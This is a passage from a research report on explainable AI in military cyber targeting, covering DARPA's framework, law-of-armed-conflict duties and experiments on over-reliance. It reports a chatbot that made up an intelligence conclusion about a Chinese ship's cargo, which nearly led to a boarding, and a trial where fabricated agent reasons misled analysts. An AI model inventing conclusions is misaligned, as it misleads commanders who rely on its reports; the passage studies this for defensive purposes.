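DARPA's diagrams show a single "user with a task", but targeting involves analysts, planners, legal advisers, a commander and the unit that acts. Maathuis describes targeting as a continuing process involving several teams, in which people need to communicate and justify a model's choices to those who work on later phases. In practice, people may pass on a conclusion without its explanation.

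A case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, shows how this can happen. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot drew on classified and open sources but made up the conclusion. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command, where it looked like any other report.

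Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) cites four unnamed sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

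Even if the chatbot had given the analyst a faithful explanation, the commanders might have received the same tidy report without the explanation. A DARPA-style user study would have tested the analyst's understanding but not the commanders'. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that forces can misidentify targets with such software even when a human formally remains in control. In the ship case, several people had formal control. According to The Maritime Executive, the sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification and selection.

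### Justifying a decision to others

DARPA wanted users to trust a system appropriately. An analyst does this if she has learned that the system's high scores are right about nine times out of ten and relies on it to that extent. But "the system is usually right" is a poor answer if the commander asks why the force should disable this particular server, or if an investigator asks a year later why a hospital lost its connection.

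The framework DARPA presented to bidders describes an explanation as something that "justifies" a recommendation to the user, but none of its five measures tests whether anyone else would accept the justification.

DARPA's typical user operates a system or acts on its output. Preece and Cerutti also consider the people who create the system, those affected by the resulting decisions, those whose personal data helped to train it, and those who examine it afterwards. For this wider group, Preece and Cerutti use the three-layer explanation that Preece and colleagues had proposed, and they want its top layer to refer explicitly to the relevant policies. DARPA's definition contains no such link to policy, so a system could satisfy it without helping anyone show that a decision followed the rules.

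### What carries over

DARPA's six questions remain useful, but they are all about the system, so a targeting staff must also ask about the target. Maathuis suggests asking why an attack would be proportional or disproportionate and, if the commander decides not to attack, what information could still be useful. In that case, an explanation of the target's location and connections may help the force decide what to monitor.

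Maathuis also keeps DARPA's division between the model and the interface that explains it. This division may be even more useful in a headquarters than it was in DARPA's experiments, because one model could serve several interfaces. The analyst could see the traffic data while the legal adviser saw the evidence about the hospital, each within their clearance. But DARPA wanted developers to design the model and the interface together, which fits poorly with US Cyber Command's wish to swap models freely.

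Testing with users carries over best. In the later phase, DARPA wanted to vary the test problems so that developers could not tailor their systems to them. An armed force could do the same with fictional networks, where the researchers know the right answers. They could change the server's users halfway through a test or plant false traffic in some of the cases. They could also pass a recommendation from an analyst to an adviser and then to a commander, and ask only the commander whether to act. These tests would measure how people cope with change, deception and explanations that get lost as a recommendation is passed on. They would show much less about whether the system can forecast effects in a real network that nobody has fully mapped.

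### How different cyber targets are from physical ones

People who select physical targets face many of the same problems. Preece and Cerutti describe military operations with rapidly changing situations, little real data for training, unreliable inputs and adversaries who try to deceive algorithms. They note that government and public sector applications often share these features. Their paper focuses on soldiers in cities, but they expect much of it to apply to analysts in cyberspace.

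| Problem | Physical targets | Cyber targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of inputs | People can often inspect an image | People see only what software records | In kind, compared with images |
| Change | A vehicle can leave within minutes | A server's users can change with no outward sign | In degree |
| Deception | Decoys and camouflage | False traffic and records | In degree |
| Effects | Blast weakens with distance | Effects can follow connections over any distance | In kind, for direct effects |
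| Data and outcomes | Labels are scarce, but damage is often visible | Labels are scarce, and effects may be hidden | In degree |
| Secrecy | Sources need protection | Sources and tools need protection | In degree |
| Several people | The same targeting cycle | The same targeting cycle | None |
| Justification | Commanders answer to others | Commanders answer to others | None |

DARPA's focus on one user's trust would therefore be a problem for any kind of targeting. The Chinese ship was a physical object, but the explanation would have been just as easy to lose if the report had been about a server.

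Secrecy matters more for cyber tools than for many conventional weapons, sometimes much more. If an enemy learns which software flaw a cyber tool relies on, it may be able to fix the flaw and make the tool useless. Many conventional weapons still work after the enemy learns how they function. A force therefore has more reason to withhold an explanation of why a cyber operation would succeed.

The contrast between looking at trucks and reading traffic records is not always clear-cut, because images can also need interpretation. Preece and Cerutti describe a scenario in which cameras in a marketplace detect what seems to be violence. Sound recordings reveal rhythmic chanting, and a person with local knowledge recognises a harmless ritual dance. The video alone does not show what the movements mean. Similarly, an analyst who infers from phone records that a building is a command post cannot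 confirm it by looking at the building. The clearest difference is between recognising an object and inferring its purpose, and cyber targeting depends heavily on such inference.

An analyst who doubts a claim about a building may be able to send someone to watch who goes in, but network traffic is visible only through software, and the adversary may control the machine that records it.

Cyber targeting also differs in kind from bombing in its effects. Planners can estimate how far a bomb's blast will reach and which buildings lie within that distance. Indirect effects are hard to predict in both settings, since bombing a power station can also harm people far away. But even the direct effects of attacking the relay server do not depend on distance. The hospital could be next door or in another country, and a planner would have to find its connection to the server to know it was at risk.

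## What the law of armed conflict requires a commander to know

Whether a planner breaks the law by missing the hospital's connection to the relay server depends partly on how hard she looked for it. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, limits what the parties to a war may attack and sets out what they must check beforehand. Its main targeting rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers usually call Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel have not joined it. But *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

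The Protocol specifies what people have to find out and decide before an attack. Although it does not mention AI, each rule can therefore be used to check whether an explanation contains what a commander needs.

### Military objectives and distinction

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces must direct their operations only against military objectives (Article 48) and must not attack civilians or civilian objects (Articles 51 and 52). Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

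The commander therefore has to ask whether the relay server helps the enemy fight, and whether disabling it now would bring a definite advantage. The volume of air-defence traffic is relevant mainly to the first question. If the unit could switch to another server within seconds, disabling this one might achieve nothing. A useful system would report what the messages are for, when someone last confirmed the traffic and what other routes the unit has. If possible, it would also identify which part of the server carries the messages. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, points out that military use does not always turn civilian infrastructure into a military objective, and that sometimes only part of it qualifies.

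Article 52 also requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object that normally serves civilians is not contributing to military action. The article gives no percentage, and Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* against treating the required certainty as a fixed threshold. A confidence score of 91% therefore does not settle whether the presumption applies. The commander also needs to know the reason for the remaining doubt. For example, it may be unclear whether the air-defence unit still uses the server, or whether it ever did.

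Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method nobody can aim at a specific military objective. Biggio and Kastelic give the example of malware that spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military data. To rule out such an attack, the commander needs information about the cyber tool. An explanation of why the system chose the server would not include that information.

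Hospitals also have special protection, because the parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical services. Zhou treats it as an open question how this protection applies to the data and computer systems that hospitals depend on. A commander who does not know that the hospital uses the server cannot ask a lawyer whether this protection covers it.

### Proportionality

Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. "Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the commander could foresee, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the decision was unlawful.

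The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, says in *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) that a commander has to consider all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect, of attacking shared infrastructure. An AI system could help by listing the services that depend on the targeted server, estimating how long each would be down and showing which connections it could not trace.

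The military advantage depends on the commander's plans, which may not have been included in the model's data. A single score that combines advantage and harm, like the relay server's 0.70, would also hide the comparison the commander has to make. She would be better off with two separate estimates and the evidence for each.

### Precautions and constant care

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do to spare civilians. Apart from the proportionality test, its duties lead to these questions about the relay server:

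| Duty | Question for the commander | Useful information from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Have we done everything feasible to confirm that the server is a military objective? | The sources, their dates and whether they are independent |
| Choose means and methods | Would another method cause less civilian harm? | The likely effects of each option, such as a brief interruption or permanent deletion |
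| Cancel or suspend | Has anything changed that would make the attack unlawful? | The facts behind the recommendation, with alerts when they change |
| Warn civilians, if circumstances permit | Can we warn the hospital? | Which civilians depend on the server |
| Choose between objectives | Would another target bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | The alternatives, with the advantage and danger of each |
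| Take constant care | What are we doing to spare civilians throughout the operation? | Civilian systems that the operation could reach |

The analyst's question of why the system recommended the relay server instead of the router beside it matters legally because the commander has a duty to choose between objectives. The volume of air-defence traffic may explain the ranking, but the commander also needs to know whether attacking the router would endanger fewer civilians.

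Verification can fail if the same evidence counts twice. For example, an intelligence report may seem to confirm the model's conclusion when its writer relied on the same intercepted message as the model. A list of sources would reveal this, but even a faithful attribution would not.

Lawyers still disagree about which precautions are "feasible". The ICRC mentions the importance and urgency of destroying the target among the factors that may matter. Better software could make the duty to take feasible precautions more demanding in practice. If a system can display the evidence behind a recommendation in seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that she had no time to look at it.

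The duty of constant care is the broadest because it covers all military operations, not only attacks. According to *Principle of precautions*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), a higher risk to civilians generally calls for more care.

### Weapons review

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review takes place before any commander has a target, so reviewers need a global explanation, along with test results and known failures.

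The ICRC says in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that these reviews must include decision-support systems that form part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. Reviewers must consider automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. They must also update the review whenever a modification changes what the system does. A force might therefore have to repeat its review each time it swapped models. Pouw and Pijpers ask in their Lieber Institute article whether a review can deal adequately with a system that adapts and may act differently afterwards.

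### Which cyber operations are attacks

The proportionality rule and most of the duties in Article 57 apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers have traditionally taken violence to mean death, injury, physical damage or destruction. Most cyber operations stop something from working without physically damaging it, and states disagree about whether such operations count as attacks.

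Biggio and Kastelic sort the published national positions into two broad groups. Under the restrictive interpretation, an operation is an attack only if the attacker can reasonably expect physical harm. Under the expansive one, which the ICRC supports, disabling a system can be an attack even if the hardware survives. Of the 24 states that mention the term, Biggio and Kastelic class 12 as expansive and six as restrictive. The other six either do not elaborate or want further study.

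Israel takes a restrictive view of what counts as an attack, but it includes a loss of function that is part of a chain leading to physical damage. Cutting the power to a military airfield would count if the attacker expected an aircraft to crash as a result. France and Costa Rica do not treat physical damage as the only test. On the broadest reading, an operation is an attack once the target stops providing its service, even if the interruption is temporary and reversible.

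States also disagree about whether data are objects. If they are, deleting them can count as destroying an object, and civilian data have the same protection as other civilian property. Only 11 states have addressed the question. Seven consider data to be objects, two do not and two want more discussion. Those that reject the idea argue that an object has to be visible and tangible, but they accept that an operation against data may be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things.

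Suppose a cyber operation would physically damage the relay server and also delete hospital records stored on it. Under the expansive view of data, the commander must count the loss of the records in the proportionality assessment. Under the restrictive view, she counts the damage to civilian equipment and any injuries that might follow, but not the deletion itself. The expansive view can also affect her choice of target. If deleting the air-defence unit's data would bring a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians than disabling the whole server, she may have to target the data instead. A system that recommends "the relay server" without distinguishing what is on it would not help her make that choice.

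It is less clear which rules apply to an operation that falls short of an attack. Biggio and Kastelic first write that the party conducting it must still direct it only against military objectives and take constant care. But in a worked example, they say that the rules of distinction would not limit such an operation, and that only constant care and possibly some special protections would apply. Pouw and Pijpers describe the question as unsettled.

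Even a state with a restrictive view needs to forecast an operation's effects to decide which rules apply. Switching off the relay server for an hour is an attack under either interpretation if the attacker can reasonably expect patients to die because the hospital loses contact with its blood bank. A commander who relies on an AI forecast to conclude that nobody will be hurt is therefore also relying on it to decide whether the proportionality rule applies.

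### The same malware under two legal readings

Pouw and Pijpers illustrate the disagreement with two fictional states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds targets, adapts to them and exploits them almost instantly, without human intervention. Several enemy military systems stop working, and the effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population. State A might consider this an attack, while State B regards it as an ordinary military operation. Both must take constant care, but only State A considers itself bound by the specific rules on attacks in Articles 51, 52 and 57.

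The two states would need different explanations of the same software. State A has to know why each system the malware may disable is a military objective, what civilian harm to expect and whether another method would cause less. Because the malware selects targets after its release, State A needs this information before release, for example as a description of the only kinds of system the malware can affect. A log of the reasons for each choice might help an investigator afterwards, but nobody could use it to verify the target before the attack.

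Under its own reading of the law, State B could ask only which civilian systems the malware might reach and what the operators are doing to protect them. The supplier could truthfully call the malware explainable enough for State B's lawyers even if State A's lawyers rejected it. If the two states shared target recommendations, State A could not assume that State B's files contained the proportionality assessment it needed.

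However, if the severe consequences include foreseeable deaths or injuries, the operation would be an attack even under a restrictive interpretation. State B therefore has to know enough about the effects to rule out such harm. Pouw and Pijpers also warn that the dispute may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold.

### Opaque models and reasonable judgement

Sullivan argues in a Lieber Institute article that opaque models undermine the judgement these rules require. He begins by saying that explanations are important in law generally. Police officers have to state their grounds for an arrest, and judges write opinions to justify their rulings. In armed conflict, whether an action was lawful often depends on whether the explanation for it is true.

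Distinction requires reasonable judgement about who and what is military. Sullivan sees the most promise for AI here, because software can find patterns in large amounts of data and may generally be more accurate than people. He is more doubtful about civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, which can lose them their protection from attack. A US Navy handbook says that international law does not define direct participation and that combatants must make an honest determination from all the relevant facts available. In a cyber operation, the civilian might be a technician whose account helps run the relay server. A commander who does not know which facts led the system to flag the technician would struggle to make that determination.

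Sullivan finds proportionality even more difficult. A model may estimate civilian harm well, but the military advantage of an attack changes with the course of the war and the commander's aims. He cites Canada's position that a commander must have an "honest and reasonable expectation" about what the attack will contribute, and Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. If an opaque system weighs harm against advantage, the commander loses control of the comparison, and an investigator will find it only slightly easier to check afterwards.

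On precautions, Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. The duty of constant care also requires the commander to keep track of a changing situation, including the military advantage and civilian harm that the system originally assumed.

His argument is most convincing where a system delivers a conclusion without the evidence. But if the commander can read the intercepted messages, she can judge whether the server supports the air-defence unit without knowing how a neural network weighted them. A transparent model also would not solve the problem of military advantage, because a short list of readable rules would miss a change in the commander's plans just as a neural network would, although she might notice the omission sooner.

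Pouw and Pijpers warn against blaming AI for difficulties that have other causes. Some come from the law itself, which leaves terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" open so that its rules can apply to new technology. Others come from cyberspace, where military and civilian traffic share equipment and proxies hide who is communicating. AI also creates problems, such as assessing proportionality with AI-generated data, but these also arise when software helps guide a drone strike.

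Suppose an analyst working without AI recommends the relay server as a target. The commander still has to decide how much harm to the hospital would be excessive, and she still can't see who uses the server. But she can question the analyst about his reasons and send him to find more evidence. She also receives recommendations only as fast as people can write them. Sullivan reports that Israeli officials credited an AI system with raising the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. A staff that could examine 50 targets thoroughly in a year could not examine 100 a day with the same care.

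Pouw and Pijpers accept that AI's speed and scale can reduce or eliminate meaningful human involvement, and that opacity makes accountability harder. They present their findings as preliminary and have not yet established which problems are unique to AI in offensive cyber operations. Their analysis narrows Sullivan's argument but does not refute it. An explanation can show a commander what a model relied on, but it cannot define "excessive" or identify the person behind a proxy.

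### The Red Cross position

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations, though they may use software to inform them. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the ICRC published in 2024, calls for measures to ensure that users can understand and challenge a decision-support system's output. It also says that someone who relies on a single output to decide whether an object is a military objective would be unlikely to meet the duty to assess all available information.

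The ICRC was firmer in its 2025 submission, which says that such outputs "must not be relied upon as the sole basis" for legal assessments. It recommends that developers enable users to understand the causal link between inputs and outputs, how the algorithms work, how current the data are, and how much weight the system gives them. Developers should do this without overwhelming users with information, and armed forces should consider deliberately slowing down at certain points to give people time to think.

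These recommendations are preliminary, and their wording varies in strength. People must preserve human judgement and not rely on the output alone, but developers "should" make the system explainable. The ICRC does not claim that an attack is unlawful merely because nobody could explain the model that recommended the target.

The ICRC is stricter about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It wants a treaty to prohibit those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the UN and the ICRC renewed their call for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons in August 2026. The malware in Pouw and Pijpers's example, which chooses its own targets, is more like these weapons than like software that advises a commander.

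The ICRC's 2026 statements on cyber operations concentrate on issues other than explainability. *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), an ICRC statement to a UN forum on 22 July, asked states to focus on operations that cause non-physical damage and to consider whether existing law provides sufficient safeguards against increasingly autonomous cyber tools. Neither this statement nor the working paper the ICRC published the same month mentions explainability.

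States may yet narrow the dispute over attacks and data. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published a draft on applying the law to cyber operations on 1 April 2026, and Zhou expected a final version by year's end. In the ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026), six states and the organisation's president urged governments to attend a high-level conference on the law of war in Jordan on 7 December.

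### An explanation of the model or adequate grounds

No article of the Protocol requires a commander to understand a computer model. Its duties concern the target, the civilians and the choice of method, so one can argue that she needs only adequate grounds for her decision, wherever they come from. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) goes further and reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis, not human judgement. The ICRC would dispute that reading.

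The argument for adequate grounds does not depend on Jensen's view. Commanders have always acted on information from sources they could not fully explain, including informants and experienced analysts. An anonymous tip may be a good reason to investigate a building even if it is a poor reason to attack it. An AI recommendation can also prompt an investigation. Suppose a neural network flags the relay server because its software resembles that of earlier targets. If analysts then confirm the server's military use from independent intercepts and properly assess the harm to the hospital, the network's reason for flagging it no longer affects whether the attack is lawful. Requiring an explanation of the model could even distract the staff from checking the facts.

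The argument for requiring an explanation of the model is that its output is sometimes the main evidence. A model may classify encrypted traffic that nobody can read, or forecast effects across a network too large for anyone to trace by hand. The commander then lacks enough independent facts to judge the target without knowing how the model reached its output. To do "everything feasible" to verify the target, she has to find out what the model relied on, whether it has worked in similar conditions and what would change its answer. Without this information, she would also not know which developments should make her cancel the attack.

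The text of the Protocol favours the argument for adequate grounds, but that argument holds only if people can obtain the grounds without the model. How much explanation the law requires therefore depends on how much the commander relies on the model's output. For the relay server, intercepted messages may be enough to establish its military use. The forecast of the effects on the hospital is much harder to check independently, so the commander needs an explanation of how the model reached it. If nobody can give her one, she can look for other evidence, choose a method with more predictable effects or decide not to attack.

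## Whether explanations improve human decisions

An explanation of the forecast for the hospital is useful to the commander only if it improves her decision. In DARPA's user studies, whether explanations improved decisions depended on the task. Other researchers have tested more directly whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An analyst over-relies if she accepts the recommendation to attack the relay server after the air-defence unit has stopped using it, and under-relies if she dismisses a correct warning that the hospital depends on the server. The review defines reliance as appropriate when people can distinguish correct from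 incorrect advice and act accordingly.

To measure this, experimenters often ask for a participant's own answer, show the AI's advice and then ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
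| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Under-reliance |

Cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice do not count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or agreed with it independently. Some experiments skip the first answer and compare people who saw advice with people who did not.

Measuring only how often people decide correctly can hide over-reliance. For a yes-or-no decision,

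$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

where *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *b* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Suppose explanations simply make advice more persuasive, so that *a* rises from 70% to 80% and *b* from 40% to 50%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 68% to 74%. If it is right only 40% of the time, their accuracy falls from 64% to 62%. An armed force could therefore find that explanations help in exercises, then lose the benefit against an adversary who plants false traffic.

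### Experiments with the general public

Earlier research gives little reason to expect that explanations solve this problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Another analysis found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

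*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an exception, a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. Mishra and colleagues cite another, in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to rely on wrong answers in particular. But a wrong answer may also come with a consistent explanation. Mishra and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can check a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation.

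In one experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined separate assessments of photographs and written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Some people in each group also received explanations in ordinary language. The AI was right 75% of the time.

Explanations improved the accuracy of people's decisions by making them more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This raises accuracy when most of the advice is right, but the explanations did not help people spot errors. Seeing the separate assessments did not help them spot errors either. People followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate when the assessments disagreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions.

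An analyst might be similarly persuaded if traffic records and an intelligence report both pointed to the relay server, even if the two sources were not independent. She has more training and responsibility than someone judging car prices for an experiment, so the size of the effect may well differ.

### Studies with security analysts

Security analysts do work that is closer to cyber targeting. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which 167 professional analysts classified suspicious emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts with brief reasons and knew roughly how accurate the agent was. A third worked through the emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know an agent was involved.

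The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible false reasons. For a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, the false reason came from the agent's assessment of a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "harmless" verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Measure | With verdicts and reasons | Without AI |
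|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analysts decided correctly | 88% | 82% |
| "Harmless", correct | Analysts decided correctly | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analysts decided wrongly | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Analysts decided wrongly | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant. The agent correctly called 19 emails in each queue harmless, and an analyst with the agent would correctly clear about four more of these than one without it. Her overall results would improve, but she would also over-rely on the agent more, because she would be much more likely to miss the one malicious email it had called harmless.

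Bono recommends that analysts skip emails the agent considers harmless, because they usually agree with it anyway. This may be sensible for a company with far more reported emails than analysts can read. In targeting, a false statement that no civilians depend on the relay server would be an error similar to calling a malicious email harmless, and without a human check nobody would catch it. Microsoft was testing its own product. The trial also does not show how much of the over-reliance came from the agent's reasons, because analysts saw them together with its verdicts.

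*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's assessment of security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each assessed 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
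| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Participants could test the counterfactuals by changing details of an alert and seeing whether the AI's assessment changed. This took more effort than reading written reasons, which novices sometimes accepted uncritically. The results suggest that analysts do better when they can actively examine an explanation. However, each percentage comes from only 96 decisions, and the difference between the two best types of explanation was not statistically significant. Every participant received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether any type was better than none. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not report separately how participants responded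 to wrong advice.

### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared automation bias in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

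In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Defense One (2026) reports that cadets were less than half as likely to make this mistake. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can already do a task have less reason to follow bad advice. The experiment suggests that telling users how thoroughly an adviser has been tested can influence how much they rely on it, though it did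 not test explanations.

A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel found the opposite problem. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants were less willing to approve strikes based on information from the AI than from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This reluctance to use a machine's advice is called algorithm aversion. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

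Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky describes these features as more detailed information, which closed the gap between AI and human advice. Closing that gap is an improvement only if the AI's advice deserves as much trust as the officers' advice. Greater willingness to approve strikes does not show that people have become better at rejecting unsound ones.

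In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales put participants in simulated battlefield scenarios involving AI that labels objects on a screen, and recorded whether they chose to shoot. The Australian Army Research Centre, which describes the simulations in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, cautions that people may not give an AI's data any weight at all. If people ignore the AI, its explanations cannot improve their decisions.

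None of these experiments tests offensive cyber targeting. Pouw and Pijpers identify automation bias as a risk in such operations, but their Lieber Institute article is a legal analysis. The phishing trial shows how experts respond to false reasons in a network security task, and the military experiments show how people respond to advice about possible targets. No participant had to identify a server's civilian users or predict how an operation would affect them.

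### A simulated junior analyst

In 2021, Holder, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, designed an AI system to advise the planner of a cyber protection team, which defends military networks. The system would act as a junior analyst to the planner. It would search reports of past incidents, known weaknesses and records of attackers' methods, then suggest who had attacked a network, what the attackers might do next and where to defend the network.

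Holder and Wang conducted more than 20 interviews with team members and others involved in cyber operations. They found that planners needed several kinds of information:

- Data: which reports and networks the system had used, and why it considered another network similar enough to be relevant.
- Reasoning: why it gave priority to one weakness over another, and which evidence pointed to a particular attacker.
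- Forecast: why it expected a certain next step, and what evidence could confirm or disprove this.
- Uncertainty: which assumptions it had made, where its data were incomplete, and whether an attacker might be hiding or altering the evidence.

Ten subject-matter experts then reviewed mock-ups of the system and consistently asked to be able to edit its information. Network maps were often out of date, and a planner might know of a new threat that was not in the database, or recognise a supposed incident as a harmless event that happened every time a machine started up. The experts also wanted to share the analysis with the network's owners, who could help fill in the gaps.

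Much of the information the planner needed was about the network and the evidence, and an attribution of the model's score would not provide it. She also had to brief her chain of command on the results and answer questions about them. A planner considering the relay server would need similar information but could not ask the server's owner to correct the map.

The case shows what experts said they needed, but not whether having it improves their decisions. Wang, Karpurapu and Holder (2022) built a test environment to find out, described in *Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment*. It contains three fictional networks and gives users too few working hours to fix every weakness. Users read the system's analysis, decide where to spend the hours and then see the simulated consequences.

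To explain how a decision tree had identified an attacker, Wang and colleagues first listed the techniques along the tree's path. They considered this accurate but too difficult for novices, so they chose a method that shows which known attackers the incident most resembles, and how closely. By 2022 they had not yet run their experiments with people.

### Wood's objection

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair AI systems. Designers can use them to check whether a system relies on the wrong features, and troubleshooters to trace a mistake. Operators need to predict when a system will work and when it will fail, which they learn best by training with the particular system they will use.

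Wood compares an opaque AI system to a military dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but he knows from long experience when it will behave reliably and when it may not. An animal psychologist may know more about why dogs act as they do but be worse at predicting what this dog will do. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but doubts that a written guide would let a stranger do the same.

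Explanations could make operators less careful. A force might assume that someone trained on one system can safely use another because both explain their outputs, or that an operator with good explanations needs little special training. Officials might treat explainability as a box to tick before deployment. Nobles (2025), in *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI*, uses the term "explainability pitfalls", coined by Ehsan and Riedl, for the harm explanations can do when nobody intends them to mislead, such as giving users a false idea of what a system can do.

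Wood supports his argument with the *Vincennes*, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He blames poor cooperation between people and machines, including overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, and thinks a more explainable system would not have prevented the disaster. Kahn and colleagues describe the same event as algorithm aversion, because Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. They suggest that an explanation might have helped the crew accept the identification, if the crew had been able to absorb the explanation under such stress.

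The experiments support part of Wood's argument. In Bono's trial, more attacks were missed when false reasons were given, and the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment responded to information about testing even though they received no explanation of how the AI worked. But Wood's alternative has a weakness. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, so reliability can lead users to stop checking a tool.

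### When people have time and when they do not

Wood writes mainly about autonomous weapons and combat, where people have little time to read. An analyst in deliberate targeting may have days to read a long explanation, look up the intercepted messages and ask a network engineer what a traffic pattern means. None of the experiments gave people this much time, so a targeting analyst may accept false reasons less often than the participants did. A reason may also be more useful to her than it was to them when it leads her to evidence she can check.

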